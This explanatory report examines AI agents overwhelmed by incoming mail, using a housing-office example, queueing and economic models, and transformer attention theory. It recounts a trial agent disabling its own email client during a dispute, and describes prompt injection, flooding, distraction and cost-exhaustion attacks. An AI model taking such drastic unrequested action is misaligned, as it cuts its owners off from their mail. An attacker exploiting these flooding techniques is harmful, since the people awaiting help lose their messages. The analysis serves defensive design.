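# Limited attention in AI agents: overload, flooding attacks and safe triage

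## What an agent reads and why its attention is limited

An AI agent's attention is limited in two ways. It can take in only so much text at once, and it may use a crowded input less well than a short one. These limits matter most when strangers can add to what the agent reads, such as email, web pages or messages from other agents. Some senders add text deliberately to hide something or keep the agent busy, while others write in good faith but in large numbers. In both cases the result is a flood, meaning more incoming messages than the agent can handle properly.

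A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when another program gives it tools and runs it in a loop. The model writes a request, such as to open a mailbox. The other program carries it out, adds the result to the text so far and passes all of it back to the model, which writes its next request. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six such agents for two weeks while twenty researchers probed them for weaknesses. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents managed their own email accounts. They answered routine email unaided and passed odd or suspicious messages to their owners, the people they worked for. In this report, a sender is anyone other than the owner whose messages reach an agent.

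### The context window

Between rounds, the model retains nothing of the task except the text that the program passes back to it. In OpenClaw, the open-source framework that Shapira and colleagues used, that text begins on every turn with files of standing instructions, which hold the agent's persona, operating rules, tool conventions and a profile of the user. The owner's requests come next, then tool results, then senders' messages. The model receives all of this as one sequence, with no guarantee that a stranger's email will carry less authority than the owner's rules. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads to make it act for the attacker. OpenClaw agents can also edit their own instruction files, so a message may continue to affect an agent's behavior long after it is gone.

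Developers measure text in tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the most text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, says that the standing instructions, every message, every tool result and the tool definitions all count toward it. So do the model's answer and the reasoning it writes before answering. Recent Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns by default, so an agent that reasons at length about each email fills its window faster than the email alone would.

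The leading models of late 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 has 1 million, while older Claude models have 200,000, or about 500 pages according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* OpenAI's top model, released in November, has 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). AI Toolbox's *Gemini Context Window Token Limits 2026* (2026) lists 1,048,576 tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, for Google's Gemini 4 models.

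A product built on a model may offer a much smaller context window than the model supports. Claude Fable 5 has a window of a million tokens for developers but 500,000 in Anthropic's chat product. The Gemini app gives free users 32,000 tokens, according to AI Toolbox.

An imaginary city housing office hands its mailbox to an agent. The office receives 600 messages each working day, averaging 300 words each. Nearly all are routine messages about things like rent statements, parking permits, dripping taps and bins. Six report a danger, such as a smell of gas, a carbon monoxide alarm or a sagging ceiling. At four tokens for every three words, a day's mail comes to 240,000 tokens. About four days of mail would fill a million-token window. One day's mail would not fit in a 200,000-token window, and 80 messages would fill the free Gemini app's window.

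An agent that works for weeks will therefore fill any context window now available. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the agent's earlier context with a shorter summary when the window fills. Anthropic recommends it as the main strategy for long-running work. Just before compaction, OpenClaw also prompts the agent to save important information to a file. This helps only if the agent can already tell what is important. For example, a tenant's remark on Monday about headaches may seem unimportant until a neighbour's alarm goes off on Thursday.

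### Attention as a scarce good

In a 1971 essay on designing organisations, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), the economist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. He compared this to rabbits eating lettuce. His neighbours had bought a male and a female, and as the rabbits multiplied, they would leave less lettuce. Similarly, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", so people have to ration their attention as they would any scarce good.

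Simon draws two consequences in the essay. First, most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He suggested that friends include their reading time when working out what their newspaper cost them. In the housing office, a clerk who needs two minutes per message needs twenty hours for one day's mail, however long the tenants spent writing it. Second, a new computer or department lightens the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it gives out, or, in Simon's words, if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (2018), a set of notes on the essay, adds a similar remark from the economist Martin Shubik that the best information system need not be the one that processes the most data.

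GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, so one pass over the office's daily mail costs $1.92, before any charge for answers. That makes reading the mail cheap, but someone still has to go to the flat that smells of gas. If the agent sends the staff 150 messages marked urgent, each with a paragraph of explanation, it has probably failed Simon's test, however cheaply it dealt with the other 450. The agent and the staff both have limited attention, and a design that saves the agent's can easily overload the staff.

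Simon thought people already had decent habits for coping, such as delay. His father had taught him never to sign anything in front of a salesman, because by the next day he might have found the hole in the argument. An agent that replies within seconds doesn't have that time to reconsider unless its designer builds in a delay.

Attention here means a reader's time and effort. Engineers also use the word for a quantity inside the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. An attention weight is the share, out of a fixed total of 1, that a model gives to one earlier token at one step. These weights do not measure effort, because the standard design performs the same calculation for every token in the window, whether the resulting weight is large or tiny. The fixed total is therefore no reason to think that a model with a full window is tired or stretched as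 a clerk would be. Either kind of attention can also fail without the other. An agent may run out of money halfway through the mailbox even though its weights were on the right tokens, or give the gas report almost no weight while it still has money to spend.

### Four harms of a flood

The simplest harm is overflow, when the material no longer fits in the window. Anthropic's developer interface rejects a request whose input alone exceeds the window, and cuts off an answer that reaches the limit. A chat product may instead drop the oldest text first. That would be a bad rule in the housing office, because the tenant's six a.m. message about gas would be the first to go. Overflow can happen without an attacker. Android Authority reported that Google's Gemini chatbot began to lose earlier parts of ordinary users' long conversations well before the advertised million tokens. The agent may also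 get no warning that space is running out. Among Anthropic's models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 automatically receive a running count of the remaining space.

Dilution can happen even when everything fits in the context window. The six dangerous messages are one per cent of the day's mail, and many of the routine ones also mention boilers, alarms and ceilings. Anthropic tells developers that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot. How much they still fall depends on how recent the model is and on the task. The strongest models of late 2026 find a stated fact in a very long input almost without error, and an agent told to look for gas leaks would probably find them. Noticing a kind of danger that the instructions left out is harder, and doing well at the first task doesn't show that an agent can do this. Dilution also affects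 the staff, who would struggle to pick out six real emergencies among 150 "urgent" messages. High volume alone can cause dilution, but someone with something to hide can also cause it deliberately.

Distraction draws the agent from its task to another one. Unlike the other problems, it doesn't require volume, since a single message can be enough. A tenant might send eleven pages about a quarrel with a neighbour and ask for a ruling on each point, and an obliging agent could work on it all morning while the rest of the mailbox waits. This tenant means no harm, but in a distraction attack someone plants text to divert the agent deliberately. Something close to the extreme case occurred in the trial by Shapira and colleagues, where a dispute over a confidential message ended with an agent disabling its email client altogether because it had no tool for deleting emails. In a housing office, this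 would have stopped the agent from handling anyone's email.

The last harm, resource exhaustion, uses up the agent's time, money, storage or computing power. The agent's loop adds to this because each round sends the earlier text to the model again. Suppose the office's agent works through its 600 messages one by one in a single session, without compaction. Not counting instructions and replies, the model processes the first message 600 times, the second 599 times and so on, or about 72 million tokens in total. At the prices TrustList lists, this costs about $577, or about $31 with OpenAI's discount for text it has stored from the previous request.

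If the mail doubles, the total number of tokens quadruples, and the later requests pass 272,000 tokens, above which OpenAI charges twice as much for input. The discounted bill rises to about $200. A sender could cause this increase for 60 cents, the price of writing another 600 messages of the same length with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model, at the output price AI Toolbox gives. Rate limits also slow the agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, lists a limit of a million tokens a minute on the lowest usage tier, enough for about four requests of 240,000 tokens each.

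A better design would open each message in a fresh session and avoid most of this expense. But the agent would then miss connections between messages, such as three tenants on one staircase all complaining of headaches.

So all four harms can occur without an attacker. If a pipe burst in a large block, honest messages from hundreds of tenants would cause several of them within an hour. An attacker can also choose the moment and send messages that resemble the ones the office most needs to see. Shapira and colleagues studied their agents under both friendly and hostile conditions, and the failures they report include denial of service and runaway use of resources. The remedies differ because an owner can shut out an attacker without losing anything useful, but shutting out the tenants would block messages the mailbox is meant to receive.

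### Ranking, summarising and refusing

Triage means deciding for each incoming message whether to read it now, later, in summary or not at all. An owner, or an agent acting on the owner's behalf, can carry out these decisions in three ways.

Ranking puts the messages in order so that the reader reaches the important ones first. It deletes nothing, so its mistakes are reversible in principle, but a gas report in 580th place may be effectively lost if the staff stop at 100. Filtering is ranking with a cut-off below which nobody looks.

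Summarising replaces messages with a shorter text. It saves the most reading for the least apparent loss, but a reader who sees only the summary can't easily tell what is missing. Suppose a tenant writes a page against a rent increase and mentions in the last line that the whole family gets headaches when the boiler is on. "Tenant disputes rent increase" is an accurate summary, but it omits a possible sign of carbon monoxide poisoning. Compaction, in which an agent shortens its own record, carries the same risk.

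Refusing keeps messages from reaching the reader. The owner can block a sender, limit how many messages each sender can send, or charge for messages. Only refusing can stop a flood before it takes up any of the reader's attention. It can also shift some of the burden back to senders, who Simon found bear too little of it. But it is the least selective of the three responses. Under a limit of one message per tenant per day, a tenant who asked about a parking permit at nine could not report at noon that the alarm was sounding.

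Most offices would combine these, but one agent would still stand between every tenant and the staff, so a single misjudgement can keep a message from everyone in the office. Drawing on Simon's essay, Hapgood advises organisations to keep more than one path for information, so that a single bottleneck cannot eliminate what matters. For the housing office, the second path might be an emergency telephone line, or a clerk who reads fifty of the agent's rejected messages each day. Either would use some of the staff attention that the agent was meant to save.

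## The theory of a reader with more messages than time

How long a message waits depends mostly on how much spare time its reader has. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, quantifies this relationship. Suppose the housing office's agent passes messages to one clerk, who reads them in order of arrival and takes six minutes on average for each, so the clerk's rate r is 10 messages an hour. Messages arrive at random, at an average hourly rate a. Reading times are also random, and however long the clerk has already spent on a message, the expected remaining time is six minutes.

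### One clerk and one line

When a message arrives, the office already holds L others on average, including the one on the clerk's desk. Each of these, and the new message itself, takes an average of 1/r hours to handle, so the average time from arrival to completion is T = (L + 1)/r. Little's law, which holds for almost any stable queue, gives L = aT. For example, if eight messages arrive each hour and each stays half an hour, the office holds four on average. Substituting aT for L gives rT = aT + 1, so T = 1/(r − a).

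With 8 arrivals an hour, a message takes half an hour on average, including 24 minutes of waiting. With 9.5, it takes two hours, so 19% more mail quadruples the delay. At 10 or more, the backlog grows without limit. This happens even at exactly 10 because the clerk can't save idle time from a quiet spell for a busy one.

Beyond that point, no reading order can keep the office from falling behind. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that have to review AI output, lists the remaining options: put a price on admission, set quotas, draw lots, or accept a growing backlog. It also caps reviewers' hours, which protects the reviewers but does not by itself stop the backlog from growing.

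The spread of reading times matters as well as the average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, in which the average wait before reading is a product of three factors:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average reading time

Here ρ is the share of time the clerk is busy, and c² is the variance of reading times divided by the square of their average. In the example so far c² is 1, and at 8 arrivals an hour the wait is 4 × 1 × 6 = 24 minutes. If every message took exactly six minutes, c² would be 0 and the wait would be 12 minutes. If instead 95% of messages took three minutes and the other 5%, like the eleven-page quarrel with a neighbour, took 63, the average would still be six minutes but the wait would be 69.

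### Letting urgent mail go first

The obvious remedy is to read urgent messages first. Cobham's *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954) gives the waiting times under this rule, using urgent and routine messages on a crowded communication channel as its example. The clerk finishes the current message, then takes the oldest urgent one, and reads routine messages only when no urgent ones are left.

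Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, a set of lecture notes, derives the result in a few steps. Let R be the average time a new arrival waits for the clerk to finish the message in hand. With 9.5 arrivals an hour the clerk is busy 95% of the time, so R is 95% of six minutes, or 5.7 minutes. An urgent message waits for R and for the urgent messages already in line. By Little's law, those add ρ₁W₁, where ρ₁ is the share of the clerk's time that urgent mail takes and W₁ is the urgent wait itself. Routine messages also wait for urgent ones that arrive later and overtake them. Solving for the two waits gives:

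W₁ = R/(1 − ρ₁)

W₂ = R/((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂))

With 0.5 urgent and 9 routine arrivals an hour, ρ₁ is 0.05 and ρ₂ is 0.9. Urgent messages wait 6 minutes on average, and routine messages wait 120. Without priority, all messages would wait 114 minutes on average. Priority therefore adds 6 minutes to the average routine wait and cuts the wait for the few urgent messages by 108 minutes.

This helps a great deal, but it creates no new reading time. Under Leonard Kleinrock's conservation law, which Virtamo also proves, the sum of the classes' waits is fixed when each wait is weighted by the work that class brings, so shortening one class's wait lengthens another's. An office can lower the average wait per message by taking the shortest jobs first, as people do at a copying machine, but in a housing office a short message may well be the least important.

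More routine mail barely lengthens the wait for urgent mail. If routine arrivals rise from 9 to 20 an hour, the clerk is never idle, R rises to 6 minutes, and urgent mail waits 6.3 minutes, while the routine backlog grows by 10.5 messages an hour. If the clerk also sets aside routine work as soon as an urgent message arrives, the urgent wait falls to about 20 seconds, whatever the volume of routine mail.

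All of this depends on honest labels. Suppose that total mail stays at 9.5 an hour but senders choose their own label:

| Messages marked urgent per hour | Wait if marked | Wait if not marked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 minutes | 2 hours |
| 5 | 11 minutes | 3.8 hours |
| 9 | 57 minutes | 19 hours |
| 9.5 | 114 minutes | 38 hours, for a lone honest sender |

The last column shows why the scheme fails. Each sender who exaggerates increases the delay others face for being honest, so people with ordinary requests have a growing reason to mark them urgent too. Once everyone does, the gas leak message waits 114 minutes, just as it did without priority. An attacker who sends more than 10 marked messages an hour can make even the urgent queue grow without limit.

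### False alarms when urgent mail is rare

The office could therefore let the agent decide what is urgent. Suppose its filter catches 99% of urgent messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 10 of 1,000 messages are urgent, the filter flags on average 9.9 of those and 49.5 of the 990 routine ones, about 59 in all, so only one flagged message in six is urgent. If 10 in 10,000 are urgent, the same filter flags about 509 messages, and one in 51 is urgent.

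If a share p of messages is urgent, and the filter catches a share h of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the chance that a flagged message is urgent is ph/(ph + (1 − p)f). When p is tiny, this chance depends mostly on f. If one message in 1,000 is urgent, the filter could wrongly flag only about one routine message in 1,000 for half its flags to be real. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change that chance.

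Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the point to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Break-ins are so rare that false alarms limit the software's usefulness, and the low false-alarm rate it would need may be unattainable. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma staff then face, in which acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

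A flood makes this worse even if the filter's error rate stays the same. At 5% false alarms, about 190 routine messages an hour produce enough flags to take up all the clerk's time, and the urgent line then grows without limit. At the earlier price for machine-written mail, 60 cents for 600 messages, that attack would cost about 19 cents an hour. An attacker who imitates real emergencies would need fewer messages, because the 5% rate applies to ordinary mail.

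### Rational inattention

A filter's fixed error rates do not determine which errors a reader should try hardest to avoid. *Implications of rational inattention*, by the economist Christopher Sims (2003), treats this as a choice. In its model, what a person can observe affects their actions only through a channel of limited capacity, so they must decide what to let through. Sims defines that capacity using the measure of information that Claude Shannon devised for communication.

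Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, set out the standard version. A reader starts with a belief about the state of the world, x, chooses what to find out, and then takes an action, y. The reader picks the strategy that maximises

average benefit of y given x − λ × I(y; x)

where I is mutual information, the average fall in uncertainty about x, and λ is the price of each unit. An employer who follows this rule when reading applications rarely turns down someone excellent or hires someone dreadful. The mistakes fall on borderline applicants, where they cost little. If the employer is confident enough beforehand that applicants are poor, reading about them isn't worth the effort, and the employer rejects them all unread.

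That last possibility is the dangerous one for a mailbox. Compared with ignoring a message, suppose that sending someone to a real danger gains G and a needless visit loses K. From the condition that Maćkowiak and colleagues give, the reader should ignore everything if

p × e^(G/λ) + (1 − p) × e^(−K/λ) ≤ 1

Take G = 5, K = 1 and λ = 1. If the reader believes that 1% of messages report a danger, the left side is 1.85, and the reader should give the mail some attention. If the reader believes it is 0.1%, the left side is 0.52, and the best policy is not to look. A reader who wrongly holds the second belief won't learn from the mail that it is wrong, because they have stopped looking.

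The theory awkwardly requires the reader to know what is worth reading before reading it. Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that people can learn good habits of attention when they make the same decision many times. For example, a personnel manager who goes through hundreds of CVs a day knows where to look. They concede that the theory fits sudden, unfamiliar decisions less well, such as those of a driver who sees the car in front burst a tyre and spin. The theory can accommodate a wrong prior belief, but such a belief does extra harm because it also misdirects attention. The office can learn from repeated requests about dripping taps, but the theory fits less well when the office receives its first report of a hazard nobody there has met.

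Another difficulty is how to measure the effort of getting information. If 1% of the office's 600 daily messages report a danger, working out which ones takes only about 48 bits in Shannon's measure, less than a tenth of a bit per message. That would be a fair measure of the clerk's effort if the clerk could put well-chosen questions to somebody who had already read the mail. Without such a person, someone has to go through all 240,000 tokens. Maćkowiak and colleagues likewise say that the measure suits a person who can ask exactly the right question, but fits badly when the person has to count coloured balls one by one. An agent's first pass is like counting the balls, since the amount of processing depends on the length of the mail, however little the agent learns.

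### Senders who ignore one another

Rational inattention takes the supply of messages as given. *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (Van Zandt, 2004) instead models overload as the result of senders' choices. Each sender weighs the cost of sending a message against the chance of getting a response, and ignores the attention the message takes from other senders' messages.

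A small example with a single reader shows the mechanism. It keeps Van Zandt's assumption that the reader has a fixed capacity, and uses a formula from Anderson and de Palma's *Information Congestion* (2008). The clerk reads 80 messages a day, picked at random. There are 1,000 possible senders. The keenest gains $10 if the clerk reads the message, and the gains fall evenly to zero for the least keen. People send until the last message only just pays for itself, so the number sent, n, satisfies

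(80/n) × $10 × (1 − n/1,000) = cost of sending

If sending a message costs $1, then 444 people write, and the clerk has an 18% chance of reading each message. If it costs one cent, 988 people write and the chance falls to 8%. The last person to write spends one cent and gains one cent on average, but also slightly lowers the chances of the other 987, who together lose about 41 cents.

A tax can fix this. If the office charges 99 cents on top of the one-cent cost and shares the proceeds equally among all 1,000 possible senders, their combined net gain rises from $395 a day to $618. None of them is worse off, because each gets a 44-cent rebate, which is at least as much as anyone who stops writing had been gaining.

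Van Zandt's model has many readers, and senders differ in which readers they value most. Anderson and de Palma explain that a small tax on messages in this model stops firms from writing to people who probably don't care, so each firm stands out more to the people who do. Van Zandt found that when sending is cheap, a tax benefits all senders if they get the money back or know accurately enough who is interested. According to the 2001 version of the paper, most readers, though not all, gain from a higher cost of sending. The tax helps because it moves the work of selection to senders, who know what their messages contain. Postage and refundable deposits are practical versions of the idea.

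Senders have little reason to do that work unprompted. In their model of bulk email in large organisations, Kong and Konstan note that writing to everyone seems to the sender to use no resources, while careful targeting takes the sender time. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) extends the argument to AI: whoever deploys an agent on a platform doesn't consider the extra searching that its output causes everyone else.

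Anderson and de Palma do not assume a fixed capacity. Their reader opens messages until the effort of reading one more equals the average value of the mail, so poor mail makes the reader open less of it. If the senders who gain most also offer the reader most, a small tax on messages to a crowded mailbox raises that average, and the reader opens more. Otherwise, the most profitable messages can crowd out the most useful ones. When the reader would read more messages than arrive, the right policy is to subsidize sending. A housing office that hears too little from shy tenants may be in that position even while its mailbox overflows with advertising.

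They also consider a reader who sorts mail at a glance before reading. This helps the reader, but crowding remains, and the formula implies that such a reader attracts more mail. If the clerk can throw out half the messages unopened, the rest have a better chance of being read, and at a cost of $1 the number sent rises from 444 to 615. Better triage alone may therefore help less than the office expects.

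A reader short of time can also judge a message by who sent it. In *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026), readers of scientific papers can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it unchecked, depending on the author's reputation, which is the probability that the paper is correct. Suppose a correct result is worth 1 to the reader and a false one does damage of 2. If the attention needed to check a paper is worth 0.2, readers ignore authors below 20%, trust those above 90% and check the rest. As writing gets easier and more papers arrive, attention becomes scarcer and therefore more valuable. When the attention needed for a check is worth 0.5, readers check only authors between 50% and 75%, and at two thirds they check nobody. In the housing office, a reader would ignore a tenant's third message after two false alarms, but would trust the caretaker without checking.

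Kuhle's result can reverse if AI reduces the work of checking faster than the work of writing. That is conceivable for a paper or a computer program. But to check a smell of gas, someone has to go to the flat, and the trip takes just as long however cheap language models become.

### Where real mailboxes depart from the models

Messages often arrive in bursts. Suppose a pipe breaks and 80 extra messages come in within an hour. A clerk who handles 10 an hour and normally receives 8 can reduce the backlog by only two an hour, so clearing it takes 40 working hours, even though the month's average would hardly look alarming. But most of the 80 report the same leak, and once the clerk has read a few, the rest take seconds. The models miss this because they treat every message as separate work. They also miss the opposite case, where messages matter much more together than separately, such as headaches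 reported by three tenants.

The clerk's pace isn't constant either. Bartolucci and Vivo find that when work piles up, the efficient response for people who review AI drafts is to check fewer of them, and less thoroughly. Some of the errors they miss come back as new work. Suppose the clerk used to get 8 messages an hour and spend exactly six minutes on each, and messages waited 12 minutes on average. With an agent's drafts, each message takes three minutes to check, but one in 25 comes back and takes another 50 minutes. The average time per message falls to five minutes, but the average wait rises to 24 minutes by Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, so an office that measured only the time per message would report an improvement.

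An agent can also open many sessions at once, so its r depends largely on budget and rate limits. What the agent passes along then waits in a single line for the person who has to act on it, and that person's r is much harder to raise.

The priority formulas also require someone to know a message's class when it arrives. For the rent complaint that mentions headaches in its last line, the class becomes clear only after a careful reading, which is the effort that priority was supposed to ration. Van Zandt's remedy has a similar gap because it relies on senders to know what their messages are worth. This tenant doesn't know that the last line is a warning, so a charge might well persuade them not to write.

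The models of Van Zandt and of Anderson and de Palma also don't include a sender who wants other people's messages to go unread. Their senders gain only when someone reads what they wrote, and they harm others only by accident. An attacker who wants to keep a complaint from being read spends one cent on a message in order to cause the 41 cents of harm.

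## How a transformer divides its attention over a long input

All the tokens in a context window share a fixed total of attention weight, so a message can lose its influence when its share becomes too small. The size of that share depends mainly on what else the window contains and partly on the message's position.

### From scores to weights

An attention head is the part of a transformer that sets these weights, and each of a model's many layers has many heads. For the current token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query. It also computes a list called a key for that token and for every earlier one. It scores each of these tokens by multiplying the query and the token's key entry by entry and adding up the products. Training shapes the queries and keys so that useful text tends to score high.

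The head then converts scores into weights with a function called softmax. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the weight on the needed text as

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + sum of exp(s) over all other tokens)

where s* is the score of the needed text and exp(s) is 2.718 to the power of s. The head uses the weights to average a third list, the value, which carries each token's content, and passes the result on.

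Suppose the housing office asks its agent which flat reported a smell of gas, and the token with the flat's number scores 12 points above every other token. Since exp(12) is about 162,755, that token's attention weight in a 1,000-token input is 162,755/(162,755 + 999), or 0.99. In a 100,000-token input, the weight falls to 0.62.

A distractor is text in the input that the task does not need. Most distractors score low, but a rival statement, which gives a different answer to the same question, can score as high as the right one. If four other messages name the wrong flats and score just as high, the weight on the right flat falls to 0.2, even in an input of 1,000 tokens.

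| Tokens in the input | Weight without rivals | Weight with four equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 240,000 (a day's mail) | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Weight lost to rivals probably also does more harm than weight lost to unrelated text. With 100,000 tokens, each unrelated token gets less than four millionths of the total weight, and the contents of these tokens may largely cancel out in the average, while each rival gets as much weight as the right answer. Liu found the same contrast in tests on small models. One model lost almost no accuracy until the weight on the needed text fell to about 0.35.

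### How large an advantage a long input requires

With no competing text among n tokens, the needed text requires a score advantage of ln(n − 1) to receive half the attention weight. That is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens, 11.5 for 100,000 and 13.8 for a million. The required advantage grows slowly, but one that was ample for the inputs in a model's training may be too small for longer ones.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, found this threshold in a toy task, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s starts with a 1. In one simple network, the first symbol has a score advantage of c, but every other symbol also pulls the result toward its own value. If a string of n symbols is a 1 followed only by 0s, the network is right only when c exceeds log(n − 1). In a random string the other symbols mostly cancel out, and at 1,000 symbols an advantage of 4.2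 gives the right answer about 98% of the time. Networks that Chiang and Cholak trained on strings of 10 symbols did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000.

Liu cites Chiang and Cholak's paper for a proof that dilution limits retrieval, but most of the paper is about overcoming such limits. It builds on Hahn's proof, in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), that self-attention cannot handle certain simple patterns unless the number of layers or heads grows with the input. One of Chiang and Cholak's remedies is to multiply every attention score by log n, where n is the input length. A score advantage of 1 then becomes log n, whose exponential is n, so the needed text receives n/(2n − 1) of the weight, which is more than half at any length.

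Later theory supports that choice. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simplified model, weaker scaling makes all tokens' internal representations alike, while stronger scaling stops tokens from exchanging information. This result justifies the scaling used in YaRN, a method for extending context windows, and in Alibaba's Qwen models. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) reports that attention at the log n scale concentrates on a handful of tokens even as the input grows.

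Scaling does not help against rival statements, however. Equal scores stay equal after multiplication, so four rivals that score the same as the right answer still limit it to a fifth of the weight. If a rival scores slightly higher than the right answer, scaling increases its lead.

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved a more general limit. If a head covers n tokens and its highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no weight can exceed exp(δ)/n. Every head in a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary has a fixed maximum δ, because each layer turns a bounded range of inputs into a bounded range of outputs. In any head that covers the whole input, every weight must therefore shrink toward zero as the input grows.

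The input length at which this matters depends on δ. On a file of about 4,000 tokens, the heads of Google's small Gemma 2B model had an average δ of 5.69. With that spread, no token among 100,000 could hold more than 0.3% of the weight. But the widest spread in any head was 14.78, and with that spread the formula sets no limit below about 2.6 million tokens. In Gemma 7B the widest was 32.74, so the limit begins beyond 100 trillion tokens. The theorem is correct, but it does not show that the heads with the widest spread must fail at the input lengths people use now.

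In real text, some distractors score higher than others by chance, and a longer input is more likely to contain a high-scoring one. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) models this with N distractors whose scores are independent and follow a bell curve. The paper assumes that a model does no better than some base rate, such as guessing, when the weight on the needed text is below a threshold.

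Take a threshold of one half. A single distractor that outscores the needed text is enough to push its weight below that. If each distractor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the chance that none does is 90% with 1,000 distractors, 37% with 10,000 and almost nil with 100,000. To keep this chance from falling, the needed text's advantage over the average distractor must grow roughly as

σ × √(2 log N)

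where σ is the standard deviation of the distractors' scores.

This is a minimum and may not be enough, because the proof considers only the strongest distractor and ignores the combined weight of the others. With σ = 1, the needed text requires an advantage of about 3.7 to have a 90% chance of outscoring all of 1,000 distractors, and 4.7 for 100,000. To hold half the total weight, it requires about 7.4 and 12.0. Under Ghaffari and colleagues' assumptions, the full requirement therefore eventually grows as log N, as in the simpler example. The square-root rule is more accurate when scores vary so widely that a few strong distractors hold most of the competing weight.

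In the same model, suppose a filter lets through only 100 of 100,000 distractors and keeps the needed text 95% of the time. If guessing never succeeds, the upper limit on accuracy rises from almost zero to about 94%. (Ghaffari and colleagues' formula adds the filter's miss rate to the limit, although a miss can only lower accuracy.) But this calculation treats the remaining 100 distractors as a random sample. A filter that picks the messages most like a gas report would keep the strongest competitors, so the real benefit could be much smaller.

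### Why position matters

Position bias is a model's tendency to use information better in some parts of the input, often the start and end, than in others. In an OpenClaw agent's context, older mail sits in the middle, between the standing instructions and the newest message or tool result.

One cause is that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Developers impose this limit with a causal mask because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, a model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token in training. The first token can therefore influence all later ones, while the last can influence only itself.

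Chowdhury (2026) works out the effect in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* for an untrained network, whose heads spread their weight almost evenly. With an input of four tokens, each token contributes a quarter of the first layer's result at the fourth position. The second layer then averages the first layer's results at all four positions. The first token contributes to all of these results and the fourth token to only one, so the first token's share rises to 52%.

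Transformers also have residual connections, through which each layer adds its output to what it received instead of replacing it. This preserves a direct path for the last token. If that path supplies half of each layer's result, the shares form a U:

| Influence on the result at token 4 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
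| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

Without residual connections, depth would make the preference for the start of the input extremely strong. In Chowdhury's formula for H layers, the influence of a token a fraction x of the way through the input is proportional to (log 1/x)^(H − 1). With 24 layers, a token 1% of the way in would have roughly 10¹⁹ times the influence of one at the midpoint. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had likewise shown that attention alone favours early tokens more as depth increases. In its model, all influence ends up on the first token, which does not happen in real models.

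Position encodings, which give a model information about word order, usually have the opposite effect and favour nearby text. One kind, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, text 12,000 tokens back loses 12 points, enough to cancel the advantage in the gas example. Another kind, rotary encoding, rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position, and trained models that use it also tend to favour nearby text.

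*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combines the mask, residual connections and position encodings into one theory. The researchers compared the theory's predictions with the measured influence of each input token in ten trained models, using 30 combinations of model and text collection. Turning the predicted profile into the measured one would require moving influence an average distance of 9% of the input's length, compared with 62% for the attention-only theory.

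Chowdhury calls the theory partly circular as evidence that the architecture causes the bias, because it takes the strength of the residual connections from trained models. Chowdhury's own test avoids this problem by using a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights. The untrained network already showed the U-shaped bias, and removing its rotary encoding made almost no difference.

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, found that in four trained models the importance of the most recent positions grows from layer to layer and the importance of the first positions fades. Scrambling the words barely changed the pattern, so it doesn't come from the meaning of the text. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that influence builds up at the start, because in later layers the last position already holds information from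 earlier words, and its importance doesn't show where that information came from. Most of their tests also used windows of only ten words.

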